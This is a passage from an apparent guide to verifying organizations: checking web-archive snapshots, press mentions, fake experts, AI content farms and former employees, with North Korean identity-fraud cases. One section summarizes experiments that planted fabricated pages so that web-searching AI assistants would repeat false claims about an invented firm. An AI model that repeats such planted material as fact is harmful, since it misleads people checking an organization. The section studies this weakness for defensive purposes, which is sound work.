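An old capture date is therefore better evidence than the words displayed under it. The computer scientist Michael Nelson has argued that web archives let people insert "bespoke fakes into our collective memory". Rosenthal replied on DSHR's Blog (2020) that an archive's interface is a website like any other and that nobody should take anything on the web at face value. Both accept that the displayed page may be misleading. Even so, a 2016 snapshot is good evidence that a site existed at that address in 2016, as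 long as the people running the archive are honest.

### When an archive's operator changes the record

Archive.today was the only archive in the study whose snapshots a site owner could not change later, but its own operator changed some of them in early 2026.

Nobody has publicly established who runs archive.today. The blogger Jani Patokallio wrote about the question in 2023. In January 2026, people noticed that the archive's CAPTCHA page, where visitors prove they are human, contained code meant to overload his blog by making their browsers send it repeated requests. English Wikipedia relied heavily on the archive, so its editors opened a formal discussion on 7 February about what to do. Mitchsavl reports in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, an article for Wikipedia's in-house newspaper, that the main objection to dropping the archive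 was that many sources survived nowhere else.

On 18 February, evidence emerged that the operator had also altered archived pages, replacing one of the operator's own aliases with Patokallio's name. Two days later, the discussion closed with a consensus to stop using archive.today and remove the existing links. Wikipedia had more than 695,000 of these links on around 400,000 pages, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*.

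The editors could prove the changes because someone had saved copies of the altered pages in another archive. At least one altered snapshot later reverted to what appeared to be its original wording, so anyone who checked only archive.today afterwards would have found nothing wrong.

Unlike a site owner, an archive's operator controls the stored files and the clock, and could create an earlier capture by adding a page and backdating it. There is no sign that archive.today's operator did this for anyone. The known alterations came from a personal feud, and one editor commenting under Mitchsavl's article objected that this was a single case in extraordinary circumstances, which is a reasonable point about how many pages are likely to be false. Still, a checker who relies on one archive is trusting whoever runs it. heise online lists Ghost Archive among the suggested replacements, but Kirchner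 and colleagues couldn't identify its operators either.

Intruders are another risk. Kirchner and colleagues note that attackers broke into the Internet Archive in October 2024, stole 31 million login records and defaced its home page. The breach shows that a well-known archive can lose control of its systems, though that isn't the same as altering snapshots.

Comparing archives helped in an earlier dispute, when the American television host Joy-Ann Reid said in 2018 that hackers had inserted offensive posts into the Wayback Machine's copies of her old blog. The Internet Archive found no sign of tampering. Rosenthal writes on DSHR's Blog that reporters then found disputed posts in the Library of Congress's web archive and on archive.today. He considered an attack improbable because the attacker would have had to get into all three archives.

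Agreement between the Wayback Machine and archive.today is still useful after the events of 2026. A site owner who can change how a Wayback Machine snapshot displays can't do the same to archive.today's copy, and archive.today's operator can't edit the Wayback Machine. If both hold the same text from 2017, a single dishonest party is unlikely to have forged it since then.

### Why a missing snapshot now means less

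Suppose a firm claims ten years of public work, but the Wayback Machine has nothing from its domain before this year. This is more suspicious if the archive usually captures genuine firms of that kind. To illustrate with made-up percentages, if 95% of such firms have at least one old snapshot, only 5% have none. An invented history would almost always have none, so an empty archive is about twenty times as likely for an invented history as for a genuine one. If only 70% of genuine firms have an old snapshot, the ratio drops to a little over three.

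The Wayback Machine never covered obscure pages very well. The Pew Research Center found in 2024 that roughly a quarter of the web pages it sampled from the previous decade had disappeared. According to an Internet Archive help page, one of the archive's data scientists found that the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of those vanished pages. The archive had copies for an even smaller share of the expired domains that Miramirkhani and colleagues studied, but many of those domains may never have had a real website. A working firm's home page probably has a better chance of being archived.

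Some recent captures are also missing. *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet* (Deck and Tameez, 2025), a Nieman Lab analysis, reports that snapshots of 100 news organizations' home pages fell by 87% in the middle of 2025, from 1.2 million between 1 January and 15 May to 148,628 between 17 May and 1 October. Snapshots of CNN's home page fell from 34,524 to 1,903, according to Mashable (2025). Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, blamed a breakdown in some archiving projects and said that some of the missing snapshots existed but had not yet been indexed, so a page that seems to be missing one month may turn up later.

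The lower figure is still an average of about eleven snapshots per home page per day, which is plenty for a checker who wants one a month. Some pages had bad gaps, though, and Deck and Tameez found 52 days without a single snapshot of the Kyiv Post's home page. Their figures don't cover small companies' websites, which crawlers visit far less often. The breakdown could explain why a firm has no snapshots between May and October 2025, but not why snapshots are missing from 2016 to 2024.

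In 2026 many publishers were also blocking the Internet Archive because they feared AI companies would collect their articles from it for training. Nieman Lab's *Over 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* (2026) counted 382 news sites that barred at least one crawler associated with the archive, up from 241 in January. Of the 382 sites, 342 were local and 93% were in the United States. The list also included European media, according to heise online's *Fighting AI training*. No publisher confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles from the archive.

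The count of 382 is a better measure of what publishers want than of what the archive has lost. Nieman Lab looked mainly at robots.txt files, which list where crawlers may go on a site, but crawlers can ignore them. In a side test by Kirchner and colleagues, when a user asked the eight archives to save a page, they either didn't request the file or ignored it. Some publishers named crawlers that Graham says the Wayback Machine doesn't use. Others have gone further, including the newspaper group Advance Local, which told Nieman Lab that it began blocking the archive outright in August 2025.

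For a checker, these blocks mostly affect articles about a firm rather than the firm's own pages. But ordinary organizations also block crawlers for reasons unrelated to hiding their past. The Baltimore Banner, a local news site, blocked the Internet Archive after finding that about a quarter of its traffic came from bots, but still admitted crawlers for ChatGPT and Claude. A small consultancy could block the Archive by turning on a bot filter.

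The archive can also hide snapshots it has already made. During the dispute over Reid's blog, a request to exclude the Wayback Machine appeared on the live site, and the archive's software automatically hid the old copies. An error message, however, does not mean that there are no snapshots. The Internet Archive's *An Update on Wayback Machine Access* (2026) explains that its defences against heavy automated traffic sometimes block real people, who then see error 429, "too many requests". Anyone who gets this error while checking a site should try again later.

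An empty archive is still some evidence against a track record if the organization was supposedly large. A company with 850 employees and six international sites would normally have some archived copies of its home page, or at least links from other archived websites. For a two-person consultancy, an empty archive is little more than a reason to ask for an old web address.

### A procedure for checking snapshots

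A checker without special tools can do most of the work in under half an hour.

1. Start from the archive's calendar of captures for the home page rather than a link the firm supplied. Open the earliest snapshot, the latest and several in between, and confirm the date of each after it loads. Pages such as "about us" and "our team" are worth the same treatment.
2. Look for a change of subject or owner. The company name, telephone number, language and copyright notice often change together when a domain changes hands. A firm that really moved from accounting to policy research should be able to explain the change.
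3. Open the list of dates for the page's parts. Differences of days or weeks are ordinary. An image or block of text that supports the firm's story but is years newer than the page needs an explanation. The list may not include material that a hidden script fetches from the live web, so it also helps to reload the snapshot with JavaScript turned off in the browser. That stops scripts from running, although some honest pages will come up blank.
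4. Look for the same page in another archive under different management. National libraries run several. Two copies from around the same date should agree on names and main claims even if the layout differs.
5. Compare the live site with a fresh capture of it. If the archive receives a noticeably different page from the one in the checker's browser, the server may be treating crawlers differently. Location settings and cookie notices can cause smaller differences.
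6. Save the evidence before questioning the firm. Keep the snapshot's full address, a PDF or screenshot of it and a note of when it was opened, and ask a second archive to save the live page. For a serious dispute, a technical expert should also keep the stored source.

The invented institute Calder Fenn Research claimed to have published policy papers since 2016, but old certificates for its domain named a veterinary practice. Suppose the Wayback Machine has a 2018 snapshot with surgery hours and vaccination prices, a 2022 snapshot with a "for sale" notice, and nothing from the institute until November 2025. The snapshots then agree with the domain records, even though the first institute page already lists papers dated 2016 to 2019.

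Now suppose the 2018 snapshot shows a list of policy papers instead. The checker opens the 2017 and 2019 snapshots and finds the clinic in both. The list of dates shows that the part of the 2018 page containing the papers is from December 2025. Somebody probably filled a gap in the old page after buying the domain. Even if the dates looked normal, the 2018 certificate would still show the vet's name, because changing how a snapshot displays doesn't change the certificate logs.

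## Weighing press mentions and other published references

An organization's web pages contain only what it chose to say about itself, however accurately a checker can date them. A newspaper article can contain facts that a reporter found independently, but often it doesn't, because much of what is printed about organizations was already written when it reached the editor. The value of a mention as evidence therefore depends mainly on how much work someone outside the organization put into it.

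| Kind of mention | What an outsider did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on the organization | Visited, read records or interviewed people who had dealt with it | It was doing the work described at that time |
| Quoted comment | Accepted a quotation, often by email | Somebody was speaking in its name on that date |
| Paid or syndicated press release | Posted text that the organization supplied | The organization, or its agent, sent the text out |
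| Directory entry | Accepted a form, and perhaps checked a detail or two | The name was on the list at some point |
| Article on a site of unknown ownership | Possibly nothing | Nothing, until the owner is known |

These grades apply to individual articles, not publications. A national newspaper may print a reported story, a quoted comment and a sponsored page in the same issue. A trade weekly article by a reporter who toured the warehouse is better evidence than a passing quote in a famous daily.

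### Reporters who don't exist

In 2025 at least six publications ran articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance journalist who appears not to exist. Mumbrella's *The case of Margaux Blanchard* lists Wired, Business Insider, SF Gate, Index on Censorship and two smaller titles. That August, Blanchard pitched the editor Jacob Furedi a story about Gravemont, supposedly a decommissioned mining town in Colorado, and he tipped off Press Gazette. Its reporters found no trace of the people in Blanchard's articles elsewhere online, and Tobitt (2025) broke the story in *Wired and Business Insider remove ‘AI-written’ freelance articles*.

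Wired had taken down its Blanchard feature in May, within days of publishing it. The magazine became suspicious because the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. According to MediaPost's *'Wired' And 'Business Insider' Take Down AI-Generated Articles*, an editor then ran the text through two AI-detection tools, and both classified it as probably human-written. Wired later admitted that the piece had not gone through a proper fact-check, as Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*.

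Furedi told Press Gazette, in remarks carried by The Post Millennial, that he thought such a writer could get away with opinion pieces and articles about online life, but not with reporting that involves visiting a place and interviewing people. That is a little too hopeful, since the pitch he received was about a town. Anyone can claim to have visited a place, but an article based on a visit usually names streets, buildings and people that a checker can look up.

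Blanchard wrote features and personal essays, not company profiles, so a 2026 case is more relevant to someone checking an organization. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Dupré, 2026) describes four freelance writers, all suspected of being invented, who promoted particular cryptocurrencies in outlets including Forbes, HuffPost and Investing.com. Such an article looks like independent coverage and appears in a real publication.

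### Experts whom nobody met

Getting quoted is easier than getting an article published. Journalists on deadline need expert quotes, and public-relations firms constantly email them usable ones. In *Faces of fakery*, Waugh and Ponsford (2026) examined 250 articles from late 2024 and 2025 that quoted experts, 50 each from The Sun, the Daily Express, the Mirror, the Daily Mail and the Daily Star. In 24 of them, the expert did not exist, could not be traced or was not named. One was a travel writer with an AI-generated portrait. Her supposed employer conceded that she was a "representative voice" for its staff rather than a person.

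The sample can't be used to estimate a rate for the British press, because Press Gazette chose five titles that its earlier investigations had already caught out. NeoMam, a public-relations studio that helped with the research, gives a figure of one in three, but only for tabloid articles that originated with PR firms, and its count includes people who exist online but show no sign of the expertise they claim. Investigators can also flag someone by mistake. Press Gazette removed one spokeswoman from its list of questionable experts after her company said it had not supplied the suspicious photograph published with her name.

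The motive is mostly commercial. Links from newspapers raise a company's position in search results, as Press Gazette explains, so companies benefit from having an "expert" who is always available. Just over 50 doubtful experts on an earlier list had been cited more than 1,000 times in UK outlets, according to Communicate magazine's *Fake experts expose trust risks for journalists and PRs*. A firm whose head of research is quoted in thirty newspaper articles may therefore owe that coverage to mass emailing.

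Publishers have begun to respond. The Sun deleted five of the seven articles that Press Gazette flagged. Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express, has built a directory of PR agencies it trusts, though it says some well-established agencies have also passed on fake quotes recently. Deletions can leave a firm's "as seen in" page with dead links. It is worth asking the newspaper about a dead link, because publishers also remove old articles for routine reasons.

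### One press release, forty headlines

A press release is the organization's own account of itself, even when a news site reprints it under the site's logo. Some sites charge to reprint press releases, apparently including the imitation Forbes editions that Press Gazette found.

Reprints also inflate the number of press mentions. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text in different outlets. They found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles. The true share in the full collection is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of it and so missed many matching articles. Of 150 matched pairs they labelled, 52 were news-agency stories, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were other licensed content, 8 were press releases or statements, and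 27 were false matches, such as login pages. Most copying is therefore ordinary newspaper business. A claim in a news-agency story may rest on good reporting, but forty papers that print it are still relying on one reporter's work.

AI has made copied articles harder to recognize. In one study, researchers edited 200 articles the way a local paper might, removing the agency credit and cutting the ending, and their software still matched 92% of them to the originals. When three language models reworded the same articles, the software matched none. Searching for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks will also miss copies reworded this way.

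### News sites without a newsroom

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, keeps a count of what it calls AI content farms. It had found 49 in May 2023. By 17 March 2026 the number was 3,006, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, and by June it was 3,749, according to La Región's *La mentira ya trabaja a tres turnos* (2026). To be counted, a site must meet four conditions:

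- AI clearly produces a substantial part of its content
- there is strong evidence that no person oversees it in any significant way
- an ordinary reader could take it for the work of human journalists
- it doesn't clearly disclose its use of AI

The real number is much larger. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) profiles the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach, who has identified more than 15,000 in French alone, though his threshold may be lower than NewsGuard's. He also found that fewer than 300 operators run most of them, which matters more to a checker than the total. Ten sites with different names and designs may all belong to one person, so whoever invented a firm that appears on all ten may have had to persuade or pay only that person. Smaller planted items, such as forum posts and online shops, can serve the same purpose, as they did for the booby-trapped pagers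 of 2024.

Some of these sites inherited the name or web address of a real news organization. Until at least 2014, washingtonindependent.com belonged to a working news organization. By 2024, according to WORLD's *Chatbot news network*, somebody had filled it with machine-written articles on subjects such as celebrities with underbites. OPB (2024) describes a similar case in southern Oregon, where a site took over a newspaper's name, ran crude AI rewrites of real articles and used a real writer's identity.

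Design doesn't help tell these sites apart. In a study of partisan sites that looked like local newspapers, reported in Columbia Journalism Review, readers who liked a site often mentioned its clean or professional look. The faults readers cited most by the end of the study, such as a home page that hardly changed, were noticeable only on repeat visits. A checker can approximate repeat visits in a few minutes by opening copies of the home page from several dates in a web archive.

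### Indian Chronicles

A directory entry seems harder to fake than a news site, particularly when a respected institution keeps the directory. The Indian Chronicles operation avoided having to fake entries by taking over organizations that were already listed.

*Indian Chronicles* (Machado, Alaphilippe and colleagues, 2020), an investigation for the European nonprofit EU DisinfoLab, concluded that an Indian business, the Srivastava Group, had run the operation since 2005 to discredit Pakistan and, to a lesser extent, China. By 2020, the operation had used more than 10 United Nations-accredited non-governmental organizations (NGOs), over 750 fake media outlets covering 119 countries and more than 550 domain names.

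Most of the NGOs had once been real. The Commission to Study the Organization of Peace, an American body, had gone quiet in the late 1970s. Its name came back into use in 2005 with its UN accreditation intact. Its former chairman, the law professor Louis B. Sohn, was said to have attended a UN Human Rights Council meeting in 2007 and a Washington event in 2011, although he had died in 2006. The Canners International Permanent Committee had represented the canning industry until it ceased to exist in 2007. The revived committee sent students from Geneva to speak at the UN about Pakistan.

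The operation then produced press coverage. Members of the European Parliament signed opinion pieces for EP Today or its successor, EU Chronicle, which posed as magazines on European affairs. EU Chronicle's journalists were invented, but 11 members wrote or endorsed articles there within six months. ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, reported the articles as the work of independent media, and more than 500 fake local news sites helped to reproduce the material. Someone searching for the subject would have found a UN-accredited NGO, elected politicians, a news agency and what looked like hundreds of local papers, all of which seemed to agree.

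The investigators made the discovery by accident, after reading a note from the EU's diplomatic service about EP Today republishing articles from RT, the Russian state broadcaster. In November 2019 they published a map of 265 fake local outlets, according to EU DisinfoLab's own timeline. They later returned to some websites, domain names and email addresses they had set aside, and concentrated on the peace commission. Much of their further progress came from old registration data, which showed that one email address, apparently named after the commission, had been used to register many of the domains, including that of a think-tank in Brussels.

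Paulo Casaca, a former member of the European Parliament, and two organizations disputed parts of the report in a published reply. EU DisinfoLab corrected or updated several details and stood by its findings, which it says the BBC, Politico and two French-language outlets corroborated. It also points out that the trail existed because many of the websites were created when such operators were less careful about privacy.

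But an ordinary checker could have become suspicious without those records, because a canners' committee was talking about Pakistan. The UN's list proved that the UN had once accredited the committee, but not that the same people, or anyone they had chosen, were using the name. The change of subject is as complete as that of a vet's domain that now hosts a policy institute, and the checker can again ask for the name of someone who was there before the change and can explain it.

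### Asking an AI assistant instead

A checker in a hurry may skip these steps and ask a chatbot whether the firm is genuine. Several experiments have measured how chatbots respond when almost everything online about a subject was made up by a single source.

For *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight maker called Xarumei and built its website with AI in about an hour. His employer, Ahrefs, has an interest in the subject because it sells tools for tracking how brands appear in search results and AI answers. He put 56 questions to eight AI products. At first, Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the company as real. He then published an official FAQ on its site and planted three stories elsewhere that contradicted the FAQ and each other: a blog post, a Reddit question-and-answer session with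 a supposed insider, and an "investigation" on the publishing platform Medium. The Medium piece debunked some of the other made-up claims before adding new ones.

When he asked the same questions again, Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers. Gemini now listed a founder, a Portland location and about nine employees for the firm. The two versions of ChatGPT repeated planted claims in under 7% of their answers and cited the FAQ in 84%. Claude still said the brand didn't exist.

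Makosiewicz scored these results for a company that wants assistants to repeat its official version, but a checker should give no credit for quoting Xarumei's FAQ, which was as fictional as everything else about it. Claude's answer was the most useful to a checker, although it seems to have come from not reading the site at all. Search Engine Journal criticized the experiment on other grounds and listed many of the questions, several of which assumed something false, such as a lawsuit. These leading questions probably made the assistants look worse than neutral ones would have.

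Guerra, Jobe and colleagues ran a larger and more careful test in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026). They made up 56 harmless topics with little or no web coverage, such as a claim that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published a single page on each. After 25 days they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. The planted page turned up in 31% of the 504 answers, nearly always with a link. The results depended heavily on where the page was published.

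| Location of the planted page | Answers | Share in which it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Established domain, more than six years old | 180 | 56% |
| New site that the researchers submitted to Google | 189 | 29% |
| New site left for search engines to find | 135 | 0% |

The established domain also had links from other sites and many indexed pages, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of age. It does suggest that taking over an old domain gives the new owner an advantage with AI assistants as well as with people. The topics tested weren't companies, so the percentages may not apply to companies.

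Among the answers that used or cited a planted page, 73% gave no warning about it. Sceptical wording did not reliably keep the page out of the answer, but it raised the share of these answers with a warning to 41%, from 16% with neutral wording.

Assistants can also mistake repetition for confirmation. Metales and colleagues showed four language models false claims about invented people, supported by news reports. Phi4, a small model from Microsoft, accepted 21% of the claims after seeing one report and 90% after seeing three identical reprints from different outlets. It still accepted 82% when a note said that all three were the same agency story. The note reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate from 76% to zero. But Gemini accepted every claim when three outlets worded the report differently, and AI can produce such rewordings cheaply.

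Chatbots did better than expected, however, in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test run with NewsGuard. But an assistant can find existing fact-checks of known propaganda, and nobody has fact-checked a consultancy that appeared last month. Assistants have also become less likely to say they don't know. According to The Decoder, the share of questions that chatbots declined to answer in NewsGuard's audits fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later. Companies have replaced many of the models in these experiments, so the exact percentages will be out of date.

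An AI assistant is still a quick way to find mentions. The checker can ask it for links, publishers and dates, and ask which pages the organization wrote or paid for, then open each page.

### Tracing a mention to its origin

1. Search for the organization and its senior people, leaving out its own website. A page headed "in the media" is a list of claims to test.
2. Trace each mention to its first publication. Agency credits, the words "sponsored" or "contributor", and a distinctive sentence in quotation marks will expose most plain copies. For reworded ones, compare the names, figures and quotations. If the later article has none that the earlier one lacks, it is probably a rewrite. The reverse is less reliable: a test of this kind by Metales and colleagues caught AI rewrites well but only 17% of the articles that human editors had derived from a shared source.
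3. Confirm the date from a web archive, a library's newspaper database or a printed copy. Many newspapers now block web archives, so a missing snapshot of an article means little.
4. Work out what the reporter saw. "The company says it employs 60 people" is the company's claim. A description of the office, a court document or an interview with a customer is evidence, and it gives the checker somebody else to call.
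5. Look up the writer and the outlet. A working journalist normally has older articles on other subjects and colleagues who have met them. The outlet should have a named owner and the same identity now as when the article appeared.
6. Contact the outlet, using details from somewhere other than the article. Ask whether it ran the piece, whether anybody paid for it and whether an editor spoke to the people quoted.
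7. Count all the copies of one release or agency story as one mention, with the grade of the original.

Suppose the invented institute Calder Fenn Research lists eleven items of press coverage. Seven come from one press release from October 2025, though two of them are reworded around the same quotation and three figures. Two more are comments by its director in newspaper articles about shipping costs, and an editor confirms that a PR agency emailed both. The tenth is a directory listing based on a form the institute filled in.

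The eleventh would matter most if genuine, because it is a profile of the institute in a regional business magazine, dated June 2017. The magazine closed in 2019, and its domain has since changed hands. A public library still has the printed June issue, and the profile isn't in it, so someone added the article to the website after the magazine closed. It may have been the domain's new owner, who perhaps sells such placements, but the institute chose to list the profile and should be able to name the reporter who visited in 2017.

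## Questioning former employees and clients

Former employees worked at the organization for months or years, and clients paid for what it did, so they can describe things that never reach a newspaper, whose reporter may have spent only an afternoon there. They are also harder to prepare than a web page, whose writer decides in advance what it will contain. A checker can ask them who sat at the next desk, why the last project ran late, or where the furniture went when the lease ended.

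A fluent answer is of little use unless it contains something the checker can look up. Suppose a former analyst says that she left in 2019 with two colleagues to join a competitor, and that the firm had just moved into rooms above a dentist. The checker can then look for the two colleagues, call the competitor and compare the address with the company register.

People with no connection to the firm can also confirm each part of a witness's own history. A real analyst studied somewhere, probably worked somewhere else before joining the firm, and has a job or a pension now.

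### Who chose the witness

Checkers usually ask an organization for references and call the people on its list. They hear praise whether the organization is honest or fabricated, because an honest one picks its happiest clients and a fabricated one picks accomplices or gives out phone numbers that its own people answer.

References supplied by the firm can be weak evidence, as an example with made-up percentages shows. Suppose 95% of genuine firms can produce three good references, and 80% of fabricated firms can too because they prepared for it. Good references are then only about 1.2 times as likely from a genuine firm. Suppose also that the checker searches for a client from 2018 without the firm's help, and finds one for 40% of genuine firms but only 1% of fabricated ones. The checker is then forty times as likely to find a client if the firm is genuine. Finding nobody is weak evidence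 against the firm, since it also happens with 60% of genuine firms.

A checker can find the names of former staff in old snapshots of a firm's website, on the title pages of reports, in conference programmes and in court or employment tribunal decisions. Many public bodies publish lists of the suppliers they pay, which can show whether they were clients of the firm. A checker can also ask a reference on the firm's list who else dealt with the firm at the time, and then call that person. This is better than calling only the listed references, although a well-prepared accomplice will have a name ready.

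A witness the checker found may have a grudge. An employee the firm dismissed is a poor judge of its management, but her complaint is still good evidence that the firm existed and employed her.

### Invented employees

Fake staff were common on LinkedIn before today's AI tools existed. In December 2021, a Stanford researcher received a sales message from Keenan Ramsey, who supposedly worked for the communications company RingCentral. Her portrait showed only one earring. NPR later found that RingCentral and another listed employer had no record of her, and that New York University had no record of her degree.

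Goldstein and DiResta (2022), in *This salesperson does not exist*, describe following LinkedIn's recommendations from that profile to others like it, stopping after 1,003. Together, the profiles listed 594 current or past employers and more than 250 universities. The accounts had also joined groups and "liked" more than 60,000 different posts. An outside company's detection software classified the portraits in 968 of the 975 profiles it examined as AI-generated, with over 90% confidence.

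NPR also contacted 28 of the universities. According to Kroll's *Rise of AI-Generated, Fake LinkedIn Profiles Raises Social Engineering Challenges* (2022), 21 replied, and none could find the supposed graduates. A phone call or an email to a university was enough to expose an invented past, and it still is. (Some universities need the graduate's consent first, which a genuine witness can give.)

The portraits were easier to spot in 2022 because image generators then put the eyes in the same position in every picture. Goldstein and DiResta expected such flaws to disappear as the technology improved, and a checker should no longer count on finding them.

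RingCentral was a real company, as were many of the other supposed employers. Some had apparently hired marketing firms that used the fake profiles to find customers. An organization with fake employees may therefore be real. LinkedIn also let people name an employer without asking the employer, so a long list of employees doesn't prove that an organization is real.

### What LinkedIn checks now

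LinkedIn stopped 11.9 million fake accounts at registration in the second half of 2021, according to Social Media Today. An executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *LinkedIn wants to make verification a portable trust signal* put the number blocked at more than 80 million but gave no period, so the two figures can't be compared directly. He also said that LinkedIn blocked 99.7% of detected fakes before any member reported them. That percentage excludes the fakes LinkedIn never detected, which are the ones a checker would meet.

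Social Media Today reports that detected inauthentic activity in the European Union rose by 46% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months. The figure covers automated comments as well as profiles, and better detection may explain part of the rise.

*LinkedIn rolls out new tools to combat fake profiles and work histories* (Sunil, 2026) reports that 115 million members and more than 700,000 companies had verified something about themselves by September 2026. Only about 9% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion members were therefore verified, so the lack of a badge means little. A badge may also confirm a workplace rather than an identity. Around 60% of verified members had confirmed a workplace, according to The Mainstream (2025).

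LinkedIn often confirms a member's workplace by sending a code to their work email address. This is useful when the employer is a well-known bank, because a stranger can't easily get a mailbox there. But whoever runs a fabricated organization can create a mailbox for every invented employee, so the workplace badge shows only that somebody controls the organization's domain. A government-ID check is better evidence that a real person is behind the profile.

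LinkedIn announced two more features that September. Members will be able to vouch that a colleague or classmate has the experience they list. To vouch, a member needs a verified profile, two-factor login and a connection with that person that is at least a year old. Companies will also be able to remove from their pages people who falsely claim to work for them, although the claim stays on the person's own profile. NDTV's *Lying About Your Job On LinkedIn?* adds that freelancers and self-employed people are exempt from a workplace check that LinkedIn is testing. The removal tool should help real companies, but it does nothing about a fabricated organization's staff list, because the people who invented the employees manage the page.

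The year-long wait between connecting with someone and being able to vouch for them is more promising, because nobody can shorten it afterwards. But accomplices could still connect now and vouch for each other next year.

### Which traces someone can add later

A former employee leaves other traces besides a profile, and a faker would find some much harder to produce than others.

| Trace | How a faker could add it later |
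|---|---|
| Job titles and dates on a profile | Type them in |
| Portrait, biography and posts | Generate them with AI |
| Hundreds of connections | Buy them |
| Profiles of colleagues at the same firm | Create them in the same week |
| An account dating from 2013 | Take over, borrow or rent somebody's old account |
| Acquaintances at other firms who remember the person | Persuade or deceive each of them |
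| Wages in the tax authority's records | File late returns, which the authority would date |

Ties to people outside the firm are the most useful evidence an ordinary checker can look for. Someone who spent four years as an analyst probably argued with a supplier, shared a conference panel or trained someone who now works elsewhere. Those contacts have no reason to support a false story. Eight former colleagues who know only each other, and whose accounts all date from the same month, add almost nothing to the firm's own claim.

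Social Media Today calculates that only about 30% of LinkedIn's members in the EU are active, so a profile with no posts since 2018 is ordinary and little cause for suspicion. It may even be more reassuring than an active one. Jones, who by his own count has helped take down more than 7,000 fake profiles, warns in *I've gotten thousands of fake LinkedIn profiles removed* that a page with a logo, several employees and regular posts can look legitimate when it isn't.

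Tax records are stronger evidence but harder to get. British and American employers report wages to the tax authority, and workers can look up these reports in their own government accounts. With a person's consent, an American lender can get a transcript directly from the tax service. This transcript is much safer to rely on than a payslip sent as a PDF, which AI can produce in seconds, or a shared screen, where somebody may have edited the page. A bank deciding on a large loan can sometimes demand a stranger's tax history, but someone deciding whether to trust an unexpected job offer can't reasonably do so.

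### Stolen and rented identities

A checker who calls the university will catch an invented person but not someone using a real person's stolen identity, because the degree, date of birth and old addresses are all true.

North Korea has used stolen identities on a large scale to place its citizens in remote technology jobs, where their wages help fund the government. The FBI said in October 2026 that most of the names and addresses these workers give employers belong to other people, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). By late 2022, the security firm Mandiant had also found North Korean hackers copying real people's résumés and profiles from LinkedIn and Indeed, according to Krebs on Security's *LinkedIn Adds Verified Emails, Profile Creation Dates* (2022).

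Some people hand over their identities for money. The FBI says North Korean workers pay Americans to lend their networking accounts, appear on camera and attend interviews. Indicator's *ID-Verified Hot Chicks* found more than half a dozen companies that send sales messages through rented LinkedIn profiles of real people who have passed an identity check. The age, badge and face on these accounts are genuine, but somebody else writes the messages.

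Confirming that Daniel Reyes was born in 1984 and studied in Ohio shows that he exists, but not that he is the person on the call or that he ever worked for the organization. The simplest test is to contact him by a route the organization didn't supply, such as his current employer's switchboard. This could reveal that the real Reyes has never heard of the organization, which research into his background would not.

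Copied careers sometimes leave duplicates too. Two profiles with the same sequence of jobs but different photographs are worth a message to both.

### Companies that vouch for people

The North Korean cases also show how front companies and false identities support each other. In April 2026, a federal court in Boston sentenced two New Jersey men, Kejia Wang to nine years in prison and Zhenxing Wang to nearly eight. From about 2021 to October 2024, their group used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get remote jobs at more than 100 US companies. The scheme earned more than $5 million for North Korea and cost the employers at least $3 million in legal fees, network repairs and other damage, according to Help Net Security's *Two US nationals jailed over scheme that generated $5 million* (2026).

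In a North Korean tech worker scheme, employers sent laptops to addresses in the United States, where helpers kept them running so that workers overseas could log in. Two American men sentenced to prison for the scheme also set up shell companies with no staff or business activity. *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that these companies allegedly falsely claimed that the workers were authorized to work in the United States. Members of the group also allegedly used background-check firms, which employers rely on, to choose whose identities to steal.

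The shell companies' bank accounts received millions of dollars from real American employers, but the companies were only passing on wages earned under false names. The statements alone would have shown regular payments from well-known employers, which are normally good evidence of a working business. A checker who called one of those employers to ask what the shell company did would have got a confused answer, because the employer thought it had hired a person.

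Honest companies can also pass on false assurances. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security firm DTEX Systems, told Lyngaas that a growing number of staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for North Korean workers and say they have completed background checks. A client may then trust the word of an agency that has seen only documents. When an intermediary vouches for someone, it is worth asking who met that person and how they verified the person's identity.

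In a later, similar case, the Justice Department announced charges in October 2026 against 14 people over a scheme that ran from 2019 to about July 2025, reached some 70 US companies and brought in about $3 million. According to Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million*, prosecutors say the scheme also involved a shell company. The month before the announcement, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop sites in Texas and seized about 187 devices.

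These totals include only the companies that hired the workers. Others may have turned the same applicants away, so the cases don't show how often reference checks fail. But in one scheme the checks failed at more than 100 companies, including large corporations with professional recruiters.

### Client logos and friendly referees

An organization can copy client logos from the clients' websites in a few minutes. RiverMerge, a suspected front that posed as a consultancy, displayed client logos. A large bank's logo is especially hard to check because the bank has tens of thousands of suppliers and no employee knows them all. The checker can ask the organization which department bought the work, in what year, and who signed for it. Confidentiality may be a good reason to withhold a client's name, but it is a much weaker one when the client's logo is already on the home page.

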